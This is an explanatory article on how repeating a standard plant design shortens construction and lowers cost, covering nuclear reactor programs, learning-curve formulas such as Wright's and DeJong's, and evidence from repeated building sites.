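# Building the same plant again: standard designs, exact copies and how far repetition shortens construction

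## What it means to build the same plant twice

Most large industrial plants are one-off projects. A company brings together engineers, equipment and contractors for one site, and the team breaks up once the plant is running. Some owners instead use a standard design, a single set of drawings, specifications and procedures that they mean to build from several times with few changes. French and Korean utilities did this with nuclear reactors, and Chinese power companies did it with coal units. Chip makers and data-center operators also repeat their buildings. Ahn and Han explain in *Korean Experience in Self-Reliance for Nuclear Power Technology* that building to the same specifications in series brings economic gains from repeated work.

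A repeat plant may cost less, take less time to build or ramp up faster, and it may achieve one of these gains without the others. Ramp-up is the period after completion in which output and yield (the share of output that works, such as good chips per wafer) rise to the planned level.

### From first drawings to full output

A plant project runs through seven stages, which overlap in practice.

| Stage | What carries over from an earlier plant | What each site brings anew |
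|---|---|---|
| Design | Layout, calculations, drawings, specifications | Foundations, water supply, connections |
| Licensing | Safety review of the design | Local permits, checks on the site, inspection of the work |
| Procurement | Equipment lists, contract terms, qualified suppliers | Prices, delivery dates, substitutes for discontinued parts |
| Site works | Methods and sequence | Ground, weather, access |
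| Erection | Work plans, installation procedures | Crews, supervisors, local contractors |
| Commissioning | Test procedures, list of known faults | The tests themselves |
| Ramp-up | Operating manuals, process settings | Operators, quirks of individual machines |

Much of the design work falls to the architect-engineer, the firm that designs the whole plant and supervises its construction. In Korea's reactor program this was Korea Power Engineering Company, while other firms made the main equipment and built the plants. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Unlocking Reductions in the Construction Costs of Nuclear* (2020), a new reactor design typically takes several million man-hours of engineering. A repeat plant needs few of those hours again, provided that the original design was finished. Électricité de France (EDF) began building its Flamanville 3 reactor in 2007 with about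 40 percent of the detailed design complete and, by one estimate, made more than 4,500 design modifications during construction. In its first year, the project had little finished design that another plant could reuse.

Repetition can also shorten the safety review. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactors* explains that the agency's rules define a standard design as one complete enough for approval and usable at several sites "without reopening or repeating the review". To make the design reusable, the designer assumes certain site conditions, such as a maximum earthquake and a range of weather. Each later applicant then shows that the real site falls within those limits, and the review covers only that check and anything else specific to the site.

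Repeating a design can greatly reduce the work of safety assessment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reduction of Capital Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) reports that British inspectors spent about 350 man-years assessing the safety of the Sizewell B reactor and estimated that a close replica, then still a proposal, would take 35 to 70. But they expected inspecting construction, testing and commissioning to take about as much effort as before.

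Construction time runs from the start of permanent works (for a reactor, the first structural concrete) to the start of operation, and includes site works, erection and commissioning. A standard design helps less directly in this period. Contractors with settled drawings do not have to stop for revisions, and they start with a work plan that has already been tried. At Laguna Verde in Mexico, where the owner built two 654-megawatt reactors 48 months apart, the last half of construction took six years on the first unit and four and a half on the second, and start-up fell from 17 months to 7. This is a favorable case because both units are on the same site.

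Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, describes a study of chip factories in which Hatch and Mowery found that yield in young production processes rose with the accumulated engineering work on them rather than with accumulated output. In mature processes, yield rose with both. A new factory that receives the solutions to earlier problems along with the drawings may therefore skip part of the ramp-up.

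Korean data in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2000 report indicate that building the same plant again saves money mainly on design and management services. Overnight cost, which is the construction cost without interest, fell from 1,150,000 won per kilowatt for a first pair of reactors to 981,000 for a second pair. Design and management services fell from 169,000 to 58,000, which accounts for two thirds of the saving, although they made up only 15 percent of the original cost. Equipment and materials, more than half of the original cost, became 5 percent cheaper.

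Overnight cost excludes the interest an owner pays on borrowed money before the plant earns revenue, so it leaves out much of the value of a shorter schedule. In the Korean comparison, construction time fell from 75 months to 53. The agency puts the resulting saving at 15 to 20 percent of overnight cost, but 25 to 40 percent of total cost including interest.

### How alike two plants can be

In the loosest sense of building the same plant twice, the two plants share an equipment list and little else. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, more than 50 American utilities started separate reactor programs. At least six reactor vendors, 20 architect-engineers and 26 construction contractors entered the market to serve them. The country ended up with 110 plants, most of them unique in design and operation. With so few vendors, many of these plants must have had reactor equipment in common, but the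 buildings, piping and controls around it differed.

Plants are more alike when the designer fixes the main buildings and their contents and adapts only the parts that touch the ground or the water to each site. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the legitimate changes to a replicated reactor: those that follow from ground conditions, cooling-water works and shared facilities, those that new laws or regulators require, and substitutes for equipment no longer on sale. A designer can also offer a few versions of one design, which the NRC compares to the trim levels of a car, each suited to a certain range of earthquake risk or weather.

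Twin units on one site have the same ground, the same climate and largely the same permits, and the crews can move from the first unit to the second. Sharing a site also makes the units less than identical, because the second doesn't need its own pump house, waste building or access road if the first unit's is big enough for both.

The strictest degree is the exact copy, which repeats an earlier plant down to its equipment, layout and procedures. Every difference must be recorded and approved. Intel, the American chip maker, made this a rule for its factories.

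American regulators faced the same question early because they had to decide what one safety review could cover. In the 1970s the options the NRC offered applicants included a "reference system" and "duplicate plants". Under the reference system, the NRC reviewed a whole design or major parts of it once, and later applicants could cite that review. The duplicate option covered a limited number of units built within a limited time. According to the NRC, a draft policy of the 1980s kept the duplicate option but named certification of a reference design as the true goal.

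A plant can end up different from its design even when that design is certified. The NRC certified the AP1000, a reactor by the American company Westinghouse, in 2006. The first two in the United States, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024 after numerous license amendments. The NRC (2026) reported that in March 2026 the standard design document still lacked the changes made at Vogtle, and that the agency expected Westinghouse to request an update. Until the document is updated, a buyer who copies it will get a reactor somewhat different from those at Vogtle.

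Building the same plant again also gets harder over time, because suppliers close, codes advance and parts go out of production. Owners also want improvements. Ahn and Han describe Korean reactors that replicated a lead plant while gradually adding changes from research. Such changes may be worthwhile, but each slightly reduces how much of the earlier plant can be repeated.

### Wright's formula

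The usual measure of improvement through repetition comes from aircraft. In 1936 the American engineer T. P. Wright conjectured, in the summary of Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, that the cost of a given airplane model from a given factory falls as a power function of the number built. Applied to construction time, the formula reads:

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

T(1) is the time for the first plant, T(n) the time for the nth, and b a number that sets how steeply the curve falls. Doubling n multiplies the time by 2^(−b), whether the step is from one plant to two or from fifty to a hundred. The percentage lost at each doubling is the learning rate:

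learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 10 percent (b is about 0.152), if the first plant takes 36 months to build, the second would take 32.4, the fourth 29.2 and the eighth 26.2. Building one extra plant saves the first 3.6 months, but it takes four more plants, the fifth to the eighth, to save the last 2.9. This calculation doesn't allow for curves that flatten altogether.

Two differences in convention cause confusion. Many authors quote the percentage that remains after a doubling instead of the reduction, so an "80 percent curve", such as the one Martin works through with an exponent of −0.322, has a learning rate of 20 percent. Wright, as *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes, stated his hypothesis for the average labor cost of all airplanes built so far, while the formula above gives the time for a single plant. This difference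 matters in short series. If the 10 percent reduction applied to the average, the second plant would have to take 28.8 months, not 32.4, to bring the average of the two down to 32.4.

The formula does not fix the learning rate. Lapré cites a survey by Dutton and Thomas of more than 100 studies, in which the cost after a doubling ranged from 55 to 108 percent of the cost before it. Learning rates therefore ranged from 45 percent to minus 8 percent, where the negative value means that costs rose with experience.

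The formula also does not identify a cause. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. Lafond and colleagues observe that people have nevertheless often treated the relation as causal and based policy on it, arguing that a government can lower an industry's unit costs by raising its output.

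### Savings that resemble learning

Learning, in the strict sense, means that people and organizations do the same work better because they have done it before. Four other effects also make later plants cheaper, and each can produce a falling cost curve that looks like learning.

For reactors, the largest saving from repetition comes from spreading a fixed design cost over several plants. Engineers call the first plant of a design the first of a kind, and a later one, built after the initial problems have been solved, the nth of a kind. The cost of the first includes all the work that doesn't have to be repeated: general layout, detailed design, safety studies, qualification of equipment and test procedures. In its 2020 report, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency estimated that this work adds roughly 30 to 35 percent to a first reactor's overnight cost. A study by EDF and the reactor builder Framatome,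 which the agency cited in 2000, gave 15 to 55 percent, depending on how much of the design was new.

At the top of that range, if nobody learns anything, the first plant costs 155 and every later one 100. The average cost per plant then falls from 155 for one plant to about 107 for eight, a drop of 31 percent. The fall in the average looks like a learning rate of 18 percent for the first doubling, 11 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. But the cost of each individual plant drops only once and then stays flat, whereas learning would keep lowering it for the third and fourth plants. The French calculation included real learning as a separate productivity term, starting with the third unit. By the eighth unit, it amounted to about 10 percent, or some 3.5 percent per doubling.

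The second plant built to a design does not always avoid the first plant's costs. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts a later reactor as first of a kind when nobody has arranged to pass lessons from one project to the next. It cites Flamanville 3 as an example. Construction of another reactor of the same design had begun in Finland two years earlier, but the French and Finnish authorities had different requirements, so engineers completed the two designs in parallel and had few chances to share experience.

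Timing makes bulk purchasing easier to recognize. A buyer who orders eight turbines gets a discount for the size of the order at signing, before anyone has installed the first turbine and could have learned from the work. In practice, one price combines the savings from bulk purchasing and learning. In the British estimates for a twin station at Sizewell, lower contract prices were expected from quantity discounts, better productivity, easier site management and continuity of work. A lower price on the second contract is therefore weak evidence of learning unless the supplier discloses its costs.

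Larger units bring economies of scale, meaning that output grows faster than cost. A program that moves to bigger plants as it goes will therefore show a falling cost per unit of output, even though it is changing the design rather than repeating it. This effect is not fully dependable. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, estimated that a station with four 881-megawatt reactors would cost 1,980 dollars per kilowatt in 1991 Canadian dollars, against 2,240 for four 670-megawatt reactors. For a station with two reactors, however, it estimated that the larger model would cost more, at 2,750 dollars per kilowatt against 2,600.

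The Canadian estimates also show how easily savings from sharing a site can be mistaken for learning. Ontario Hydro priced whole stations in advance, each on a single site. A station with one 670-megawatt unit came to 3,140 dollars per kilowatt, one with two units to 2,600 and one with four to 2,240. These falls of 17 and 14 percent per doubling look like a very respectable learning rate, but they combine the savings from common buildings and services with whatever the crews might have learned.

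## How experience curves are written, and when they flatten

In the example of a 36-month first plant and a learning rate of 10 percent, Wright's formula gives 26.2 months for the eighth plant, 19.1 for the 64th and 12.6 for the 1,024th, and the result keeps falling toward zero as more plants are built. Every plant takes some minimum time to build, so the formula must eventually fail. Since the 1940s engineers and economists have proposed other curves, in which improvement starts late, fades or stops at a floor. Eight plants are seldom enough to show which curve is right, but for a thousand plants the choice of curve can double the predicted construction time.

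### What Wright measured

Wright studied the production of a small two-seater airplane. Elshaw (2021) recounts in *A New Learning Curve for Department of Defense Acquisition Programs* that the average labor cost per airplane fell by 20 percent with each doubling of output. Wright attributed this to workers who grew used to the processes and had better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he looked only at better manufacture of a fixed design, not at gains from new designs. An owner who repeats a standard plant is in a similar position because the design is fixed, although Wright's workers were in a factory and not on a building site.

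J. R. Crawford, at the aircraft maker Lockheed, applied the power law to each unit instead of to Wright's running average, and the plant example uses his version. Elshaw generated unit costs from Crawford's formula with a learning rate of 10 percent, then fitted Wright's version to them and got a rate of only 7 percent.

A running average also smooths out the differences between good and bad units, so any curve through it appears to fit better. Elshaw cites an experiment by Cullis and colleagues, who generated artificial data from both versions and added small random errors. The usual measures of fit overwhelmingly favored the average version. A smooth curve of average costs is therefore weaker evidence of steady learning than it appears.

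### Late starts, floors and fading rates

Many of the later curves come from military aircraft production, where buyers needed to budget for long runs. Hogan (2020) reviews the best known of them in *An Analysis of Learning Curve Theory & Diminishing Rates of Learning*.

Some builders have relevant experience before a series begins. A 1949 study at the Stanford Research Institute allowed for this with a constant B. The resulting Stanford-B curve is:

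T(n) = A × (n + B)^(−b)

B is the number of earlier plants that the builder's experience is worth, usually between one and ten. A is the time that a builder with no experience would need for a first plant. With B = 4, a builder starts its series where a novice would start its fifth plant. If the experienced builder's first plant in the series takes 36 months, its eighth takes 31.5. Progress is slower than on Wright's curve because the builder made the easiest gains before the series began. After many plants the head start stops mattering, and each doubling of the number built cuts construction time by almost the full 10 percent.

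DeJong's curve, from 1957, has a floor:

T(n) = T(1) × [M + (1 − M) × n^(−b)]

M is the share of the work that practice cannot shorten. DeJong was thinking of machine work, because a machine takes as long to make the thousandth part as the first. The curve is the same as Wright's when M = 0 and flat when M = 1. When M = 0.5, half of the 36 months is fixed and the other half falls by 10 percent with each doubling. The eighth plant then takes 31.1 months, the 64th 27.6 and the 1,024th 24.3.

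G. W. Carr's S-curve of 1946 has both the late start and the floor:

T(n) = A × [M + (1 − M) × (n + B)^(−b)]

On a graph with logarithmic scales it falls gently at first, then more steeply, then gently again.

All of these curves need a doubling of the number built for each further step. An exponential approach to a limit gets there much sooner. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995), in *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, describe it as a popular way to represent efficiency, which grows in proportion to the distance still to go. For construction time it reads:

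T(n) = L + (T(1) − L) × e^(−k(n−1))

L is the limit and k is the speed at which construction time approaches it. Each plant closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the limit. With a limit of 25.7 months and 35 percent of the gap closed each time, the eighth plant takes 26.2 months, the same as on Wright's curve. The 64th plant and every later one take 25.7 months.

In 2018 E. R. Boone, at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, proposed a curve whose learning rate itself declines as output grows. For single units it is:

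T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b/(1 + n/c))

The constant c, which Boone called the decay value, determines how quickly the exponent shrinks. At the plant whose number equals c, the exponent is half its starting value. When c is very large, the curve nearly matches Wright's. The exponent eventually shrinks so fast that predicted times begin to rise. With c at 1,000, the time in the plant example falls to a minimum of 18.4 months around the 226th plant, rises to 21.4 by the 1,024th and would eventually return to 36. Boone's formula may describe a finished production run well, but it is unreliable for predictions beyond the data.

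| Curve (first plant 36 months) | 8th plant | 64th plant | 1,024th plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's power law, 10 percent | 26.2 | 19.1 | 12.6 |
| Stanford-B, B = 4 | 31.5 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| DeJong, M = 0.5 | 31.1 | 27.6 | 24.3 |
| S-curve, B = 4 and M = 0.5 | 34.0 | 30.8 | 27.2 |
| Exponential, limit 25.7 | 26.2 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Boone, c = 1,000 | 26.3 | 19.9 | 21.4 |

The Stanford-B and DeJong curves differ by less than half a month at the eighth plant and by more than eight months at the 1,024th. If progress is slower than Wright's curve predicts, the owner can't tell from this alone whether the builder started with experience, in which case improvement will continue, or is approaching a minimum construction time.

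### Telling the curves apart after eight plants

The eighth plant on DeJong's curve takes five months longer than on Wright's, a difference that could be hard to see in real construction times. Bad weather, a late turbine or a dispute with a contractor can delay any plant by several months, including the first, so nobody knows exactly where the curve begins.

Suppose the scatter is 10 percent, or about three months. If an analyst fits Wright's formula to eight plants whose true learning rate is 10 percent, the estimate will fall between 3 and 16 percent in 19 cases out of 20. If the plants follow DeJong's curve instead, the same fit will give about 5 percent on average, which is inside that range. The two average estimates are about 1.5 standard errors apart, and analysts usually want at least 2 before they call a difference real. Reaching 2 would take about a dozen plants.

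Even this comparison makes the curves look easier to tell apart than they would be in practice, because it fixes the learning rate on DeJong's curve at 10 percent, which an analyst would have to estimate. If the compressible half of the work falls by 23 percent with each doubling, DeJong's curve stays within three weeks of Wright's for all eight plants. For the 1,024th it gives 19.3 months, about 50 percent more than Wright's 12.6. The exponential curve in the table ends at twice Wright's figure, but it also stays within three weeks of Wright's up to the eighth plant, so no realistic record of eight construction times could distinguish the three curves.

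The first eight plants cover three doublings of the number built, and the first thousand cover almost ten. A forecast for the thousandth plant made from the first eight therefore depends mostly on doublings the program has not reached, and on an assumption about the curve that nobody can test with data from the early plants.

### Plateaus in production records

Aircraft makers have built some models in the hundreds or thousands, and their records sometimes show the curve flattening. The US Air Force commissioned a study from the RAND research institute after noticing that the standard curves underestimated labor costs at the end of a run. Harold Asher's study, published in 1956, split the work on an airframe into four groups of workshops. Hogan reports that the groups had different learning rates and that their curves flattened, some at about 100 units and others at about 1,000.

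Asher's explanation for the flattening is mostly arithmetic. When one part of a job improves quickly and another slowly, the slow part makes up a growing share of what is left, so the total improves less with each doubling. Wright had already noticed this effect in the total cost of an airplane, which combines labor, materials and overhead. DeJong's curve is the extreme case, in which one part doesn't improve at all. The problem may affect construction time even more than cost, because tasks overlap. Once a task is fast enough that nothing waits for it, further practice at it doesn't bring the opening date forward.

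N. Baloff proposed a plateau model in 1965, in which improvement follows Wright's formula for a time and then stops. He found that plateaus were more likely where machines did the work than where people did. Others have partly blamed managers who will not invest in further improvement or do not believe it is possible. Elshaw cites a review by Jaber, who found "no tangible consensus among researchers as to what causes learning curves to plateau".

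Forgetting, the loss of know-how over time, can also produce a plateau. Bongers (2017), whose work Hogan describes, replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that partly decays:

E(t) = λ × E(t−1) + q(t)

E is the stock of experience, q the number of units built in the period and λ the share of the old stock that survives. If a company builds the same number each period, the stock settles at q/(1 − λ) and improvement stops, even though the cumulative count keeps rising. Only building faster raises the stock again. Bongers fitted this model to three American fighter aircraft and found a statistically significant λ for only one, the F/A-18E/F. Its value of 0.072 implies that the manufacturer would lose about 93% of its accumulated experience from one period to the next. Since only one of the three aircraft gave a significant result, this is weak evidence for such rapid forgetting.

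Tests of DeJong's curve on airframes suggest a small incompressible share. Using data on 1,156 F-15 fighters, Moore and colleagues estimated the learning rate from the earliest variants and applied it to the later ones, with values of M up to 0.20. DeJong's curve was more accurate than Wright's at M = 0.05 and became less accurate as M rose. At M = 0.05, the 1,024th plant in the example would take 13.7 months, hardly more than on Wright's curve. Plants may have a larger incompressible share, though, because airframe assembly is largely handwork, while concrete takes as long to harden on the fiftieth plant as on the first. The F-15 results don't support an M of 0.5, but they don't rule it out for plants.

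In the broadest test of flattening, Hogan and Elshaw, who was Boone's thesis adviser, fitted Boone's curve to records from 1957 to 2018 for 169 items of US military equipment, from data links and wings to complete aircraft. They compared it with Crawford's formula and, for 140 items with unbroken records, with Wright's average. Boone's curve had less error for about 42 percent of the items and about the same error for 51 percent. Where it did better, its error was 14 to 45 percent lower on average, depending on the measure.

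This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Boone's curve has one more constant than the others and reproduces them when c is large enough, so it can hardly fit worse. Hogan and Elshaw also fitted each curve to the whole production run, so they did not test whether a curve fitted to the early units could forecast the later ones, which is what the planner of a long series needs.

They had their own doubts about the theory behind the curve. If learning fades late in a run, Crawford's formula should underestimate costs in the last quarter of production. It did so for 47.6 percent of the items, about what chance would produce. Where Boone's curve was clearly better, its advantage was statistically significant only in the first quarter of the run, and it did worse in the middle. In the theory's favor, 77 percent of items either had plateaued and were fitted better by Boone's curve,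 or had not plateaued and were not. Elshaw concludes that some production runs flatten but that nobody has yet explained which ones.

Boone's curve had its clearest advantage, about 26 percent less error, in figures for whole aircraft rather than parts. It also did better on costs in dollars than on labor hours. This pattern agrees with Asher, who would expect flattening where many kinds of cost are mixed, as they are in both whole-aircraft figures and dollar totals. But the variables in this analysis explained less than 7 percent of the differences between items, so the pattern is at most weak evidence for Asher's view.

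### Why improvement might follow a power law

In 1986 J. F. Muth proposed a model in which someone with neither skill nor memory tries new ways of doing a job at random and keeps a new way only if it is cheaper. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains and extends the model. Suppose the cost of each new idea is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When the current cost is 0.5, half of all new ideas are improvements, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred is. Successes halve the cost on average, and each takes about twice as many tries as the last. Cost therefore falls in inverse proportion to the number of tries, which is a power law with a learning rate of 50 percent.

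Real technologies improve more slowly than that, and McNerney and colleagues attribute the difference to connections between parts. In their version a design has many components, and a change to one of them also alters the costs of others. A trial goes as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect, including itself.
3. Draw new costs for all of them.
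4. Keep the change if their total cost is lower, and otherwise discard it.

If each change affects d components, the exponent in Wright's formula becomes:

b = 1/(γ × d)

Here γ stands for the difficulty of improving a single component. The number of components in the whole design does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. Improvement is slower when each change affects more parts, because a change that helps one part usually makes another worse. If γ is 1 and each component's cost has fallen to a tenth of its maximum possible value, one trial in ten succeeds for a component on its own, compared with about one in 220 for a group of three linked components.

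When γ × d is 3, the learning rate is about 20 percent, the figure Wright found. The 10 percent in the plant example corresponds to a γ × d of about 6.6. The model implies slow learning in a plant where moving one pipe means moving cables, supports and a doorway. Designing the plant in modules that engineers can change separately would speed up learning. Some components are also harder to improve than others. The harder ones come to make up most of the cost, and the total then falls in rare large steps with long flat stretches between them. An owner in the middle of such a stretch could mistake it for a permanent plateau.

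McNerney and colleagues suggested how to test the formula against maps of real designs but did not run the test. They concede that a capable engineer should do better than random trials. Costs in their model can fall to zero, and adding a floor would turn its power law into something like DeJong's curve. Progress in the model depends on attempts at improvement, and the number of units built is only a proxy for them. By this logic, an owner who forbids every change learns nothing from the hundredth copy, unless crews remain free to improve the way they work.

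Jovanovic and Nyarko describe a different kind of learning, in which people look for the best way to run a process that does not itself change. Someone chooses a setting, such as the speed of a production line, without knowing the ideal one. The ideal also varies a little from day to day. Each run gives a noisy clue, and the errors shrink as clues accumulate. In the simplest case expected efficiency after τ runs is:

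E(q) = A × (1 − x(τ) − σ²)

A is the efficiency under perfect conditions, x(τ) is the remaining uncertainty about the best average setting, and σ² is the day-to-day variation. x(τ) falls to zero with experience, but σ² remains, so efficiency levels off at A × (1 − σ²). For an activity with N tasks, the term in brackets is raised to the power N because a mistake in one task reduces the value of all the others. Complex activities can therefore improve more with experience, but they take longer to learn.

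The simple one-task formula did not always fit. In data on about 3,100 operations to widen blocked heart arteries, it explained only 31 percent of the variation and predicted that surgeons would finish learning early, but they were still improving after hundreds of operations. Jovanovic and Nyarko got a much better fit by combining a simple task with a complex one. They still expect the gains on any single process to have a limit, and they attribute long-run growth to new inventions. A strictly repeated plant resembles their case more than McNerney's, because the owner is learning to carry out one design well rather than searching for a better one.

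### Output, time or demand

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) made the largest comparison of formulas, covering whole industries, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected costs and output for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar cells, aluminum and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year, they fitted six formulas to the data up to that point and checked the forecasts against later data. Besides Wright's law, they tested a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output. A third formula, from Goddard, uses only annual output to represent economies of scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year delay and two mixtures of these formulas.

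Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods. A mixture of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. None of the six formulas sets a floor on cost, so the comparison does not show whether curves with plateaus would have done better. The errors also grow quickly as forecasts look further ahead. Using solar power costs up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, within a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents for 2030, within a range of 0.4 to 11.

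Wright's and Moore's laws perform alike because output in most of these industries grew at a roughly constant percentage each year. Sahal had pointed out the consequence earlier. If cost falls at rate m per year and cumulative output grows at rate g, then cost is also a power law of output, with exponent:

b = m/g

In such data, nobody can tell whether output or the passage of time brought the cost down. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecasts only slightly better than Moore's, and that their forecasts usually miss in the same direction by similar amounts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the costs of 53 technologies as a function of time alone and still accurately estimated how large the forecast errors would be.

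Whether output or time drives the improvement matters to a plant builder as soon as the pace changes. Suppose a company doubles its total number of plants every two years and construction time falls by 10 percent with each doubling. Going from one plant to 1,024 would take 20 years. Now suppose the company does it in 10 years. The last plant takes 12.6 months to build if output drives the improvement, but 21.3 months if the improvement comes with time, as suppliers, tools and software get better at their own pace. The question matters more when a company builds many plants at once.

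A count of units may not capture all the experience that matters. Lapré cites two studies, one of bomber production and one of a tire cord factory, in which the highest output reached so far explained improvement better than cumulative output or calendar time did. Factories seem to have learned most when a higher pace forced them to solve new problems. Lapré also cites Li and Rajagopalan, who found that the number of defective units made so far explained improvement better than the number of good ones.

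Causation can also run from expected sales to lower costs. Lapré describes a study of a large chemical producer in which Sinclair and colleagues concluded that research projects had lowered costs and cumulative output had not. Managers chose those projects based on expected sales, which past output predicted well. Lower costs also attract more orders, which add to cumulative output. Similarly, owners tend to order more plants of the same design when the first few go well, and to drop it after two or three when they go badly. The long series that analysts study are therefore mostly designs that went well, and some of the improvement in them may come from that selection.

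## Why building sites learn more slowly than factory lines

Car makers count the defects on their assembly lines, so researchers can follow learning week by week. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) did this in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, using detailed records from one plant of a major producer. Average defects per car fell by about 70 percent in the first eight weeks of production, then kept falling far more slowly. When the plant started a second shift, the new shift's defect rate began close to the level the first shift had reached.

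Levitt and colleagues found that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge themselves, which they link to the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, if a clip keeps breaking and an engineer changes the tool used to fit it, everyone who later works at that station has the better tool, even if they never saw a clip break.

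A building site has fewer ways than a factory line to keep what was learned on a job, because the tools, layout and crews are gone when the job ends. Sites still improve with repetition, and by the 1960s several European countries had measured the improvement.

### Learning rates on repeated buildings

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Effect of Repetition on Building Operations and Processes on Site* (1965) brought together results from twelve countries. European governments were short of both housing and building workers at the time, and they wanted to know whether long series of identical buildings would help. The evidence was uneven, and bad weather, breaks or changes of crew had disturbed almost every series. Even so, *The repetition effect in building and construction works* (Gottlieb and Haugbølle, 2010), a literature review for a planned Danish railway, noted that researchers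 still regarded the 1965 study as the most elaborate on the subject. The review's main search found only 27 relevant articles.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe found that on well-organized sites, the running average of total labor time per unit fell by 8 to 13 percent with each doubling of the number built. Wright had found a 20 percent fall for an airplane, using the same measure. The average halves by about the ninth unit at 20 percent per doubling, but not until about the 96th at 10 percent.

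| Repeated work | Labor at the start | Labor at the end | Where the gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 identical flats, Netherlands | 1,990 hours per flat | 732 hours | Still falling slightly |
| 5 identical apartment blocks, Poland | 100 (index) | 66 | Series too short to tell |
| Frames of 20 storeys in 5 buildings, Finland | 1,980 hours per storey | 480 hours | Still falling |
| Storeys of 9 identical towers, France | Second storey 24 percent above the sixth | About the same as the sixth | Sixth storey |
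| 553 room-sized steel molds for concrete, France | 2.8 days per unit | 0.79 days | About the 100th unit |

The French towers show that a crew may have little more to gain from repetition once it is used to the work. Each tower had fifteen identical storeys above the ground floor. The third storey took 12 percent more labor than the sixth, the fourth 8 percent and the fifth about 4 percent. In all, the running-in period added only 6 percent to the total hours, so a crew that knew the work from the first day could have saved no more than that.

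At another French building, nearly all the improvement came between the first storey and the second. The running average of labor per storey makes the learning look steep and steady, because it fell from 32,000 hours after the first storey to 5,500 after the last. The later storeys must have averaged fewer than 4,000 hours each, and their hours rose slightly with height.

Building researchers also disagreed about the shape of the curve. Swedish and Finnish researchers fitted Wright's formula. The Norwegian Building Research Institute preferred an exponential curve that levels off at a limit, and assumed for planning that a crew often starts a new job at half its eventual speed. The choice of curve made little difference for series of the usual length.

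Labor and construction time don't always fall together. On six identical buildings in Kiev, labor productivity rose only slightly, but the cranes did much more work and construction time fell greatly. As crews get faster, a manager can either speed up the whole sequence or keep the same pace with fewer workers. The second choice makes the building cheaper but doesn't shorten the schedule.

Czech builders calculated that the cost of a flat would fall by 9.4 percent, or about 3 percent per doubling, if a series of identical flats grew from 250 to 2,250. Site labor accounted for only 1.6 percentage points of that fall because it made up about a tenth of the original cost. Overhead accounted for 3.9 points. Materials were three quarters of the cost and hardly got cheaper. These figures are a contractor's calculations, not the recorded costs of a finished series, but they show why a good learning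 rate in labor hours can produce only a small one in cost.

Later studies often compare large contracts with small ones, which mixes the effects of learning and scale. Gottlieb and Haugbølle reproduce Danish housing figures in which the number of dwellings in a project accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in cost per square meter. The dwellings were not necessarily identical, so bulk buying could explain much of that relationship.

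### What holds a site back

One reason is that power plants are built in far smaller numbers than factory goods. A factory that makes a thousand cars a day completes ten doublings of its total output, from the first car to the 1,024th, by its second day at full speed. A company that finishes two power plants a year would need 512 years. Much of the work inside a plant, such as welds, cable runs and sections of wall, does repeat long before the plant is finished. If the French storeys are any guide, crews learn most of what they can about this work on the first plant. The jobs left to improve on later plants are those done once per plant, such as setting the largest vessel in place or starting the whole system for the first time. A crew may wait years for a second attempt at these.

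The UN Economic Commission for Europe found that the time needed for simple operations soon levels off, while complex operations improve more slowly and for longer. Large teams also need more time to learn to work together. Where a machine sets the pace, there may be no improvement at all. On a West German site, the labor needed to set up molds for concrete fell by 25 percent from the first floor to the second, but the labor for pouring stayed about level over the first eight rounds. The concrete mixer set the pace of pouring, and the hours dropped only when the builders reorganized the mixing.

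The evidence on weather is direct but limited to short disruptions. The French crews who put up steel molds did markedly less per day in December, January and March than in the surrounding months, and rain twice interrupted a Swedish carpentry crew's improvement. Wet work such as bricklaying and concreting suffered more than assembly with dry joints. There is less evidence on differences in ground. In the Finnish series, labor rose slightly each time the crews moved from the top floor of one building to the bottom floor of the next, probably because the ground floors were not quite identical. Those buildings shared a site, though, and a plant in another region faces a larger change of ground.

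Breaks between jobs add more labor than managers tend to assume. In Finland, a contractor built 39 prefabricated houses, stopped, and later built six more. The first three of the six took noticeably more labor than the last of the 39. On a Swedish housing site, replacing the roofing crew after the fourth house added 47 man-hours. These figures support the view that dispersing a crew loses part of what it has learned.

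In another Finnish case, though, a contractor built six identical apartment buildings in three pairs and used different workers for the second pair. The new crew had the same equipment as the first, but its hours and wages were 11 to 15 percent lower. It may just have been a better crew, or it may have benefited from something other than its own experience, as the second shift in the car plant did. Over five years, another Finnish contractor cut its labor from about nine hours per cubic meter of building to about four, even though it worked on different sites. The same supervisors and organization ran the jobs throughout, and the UN study attributes most of the improvement to their experience, though methods and machinery also improved.

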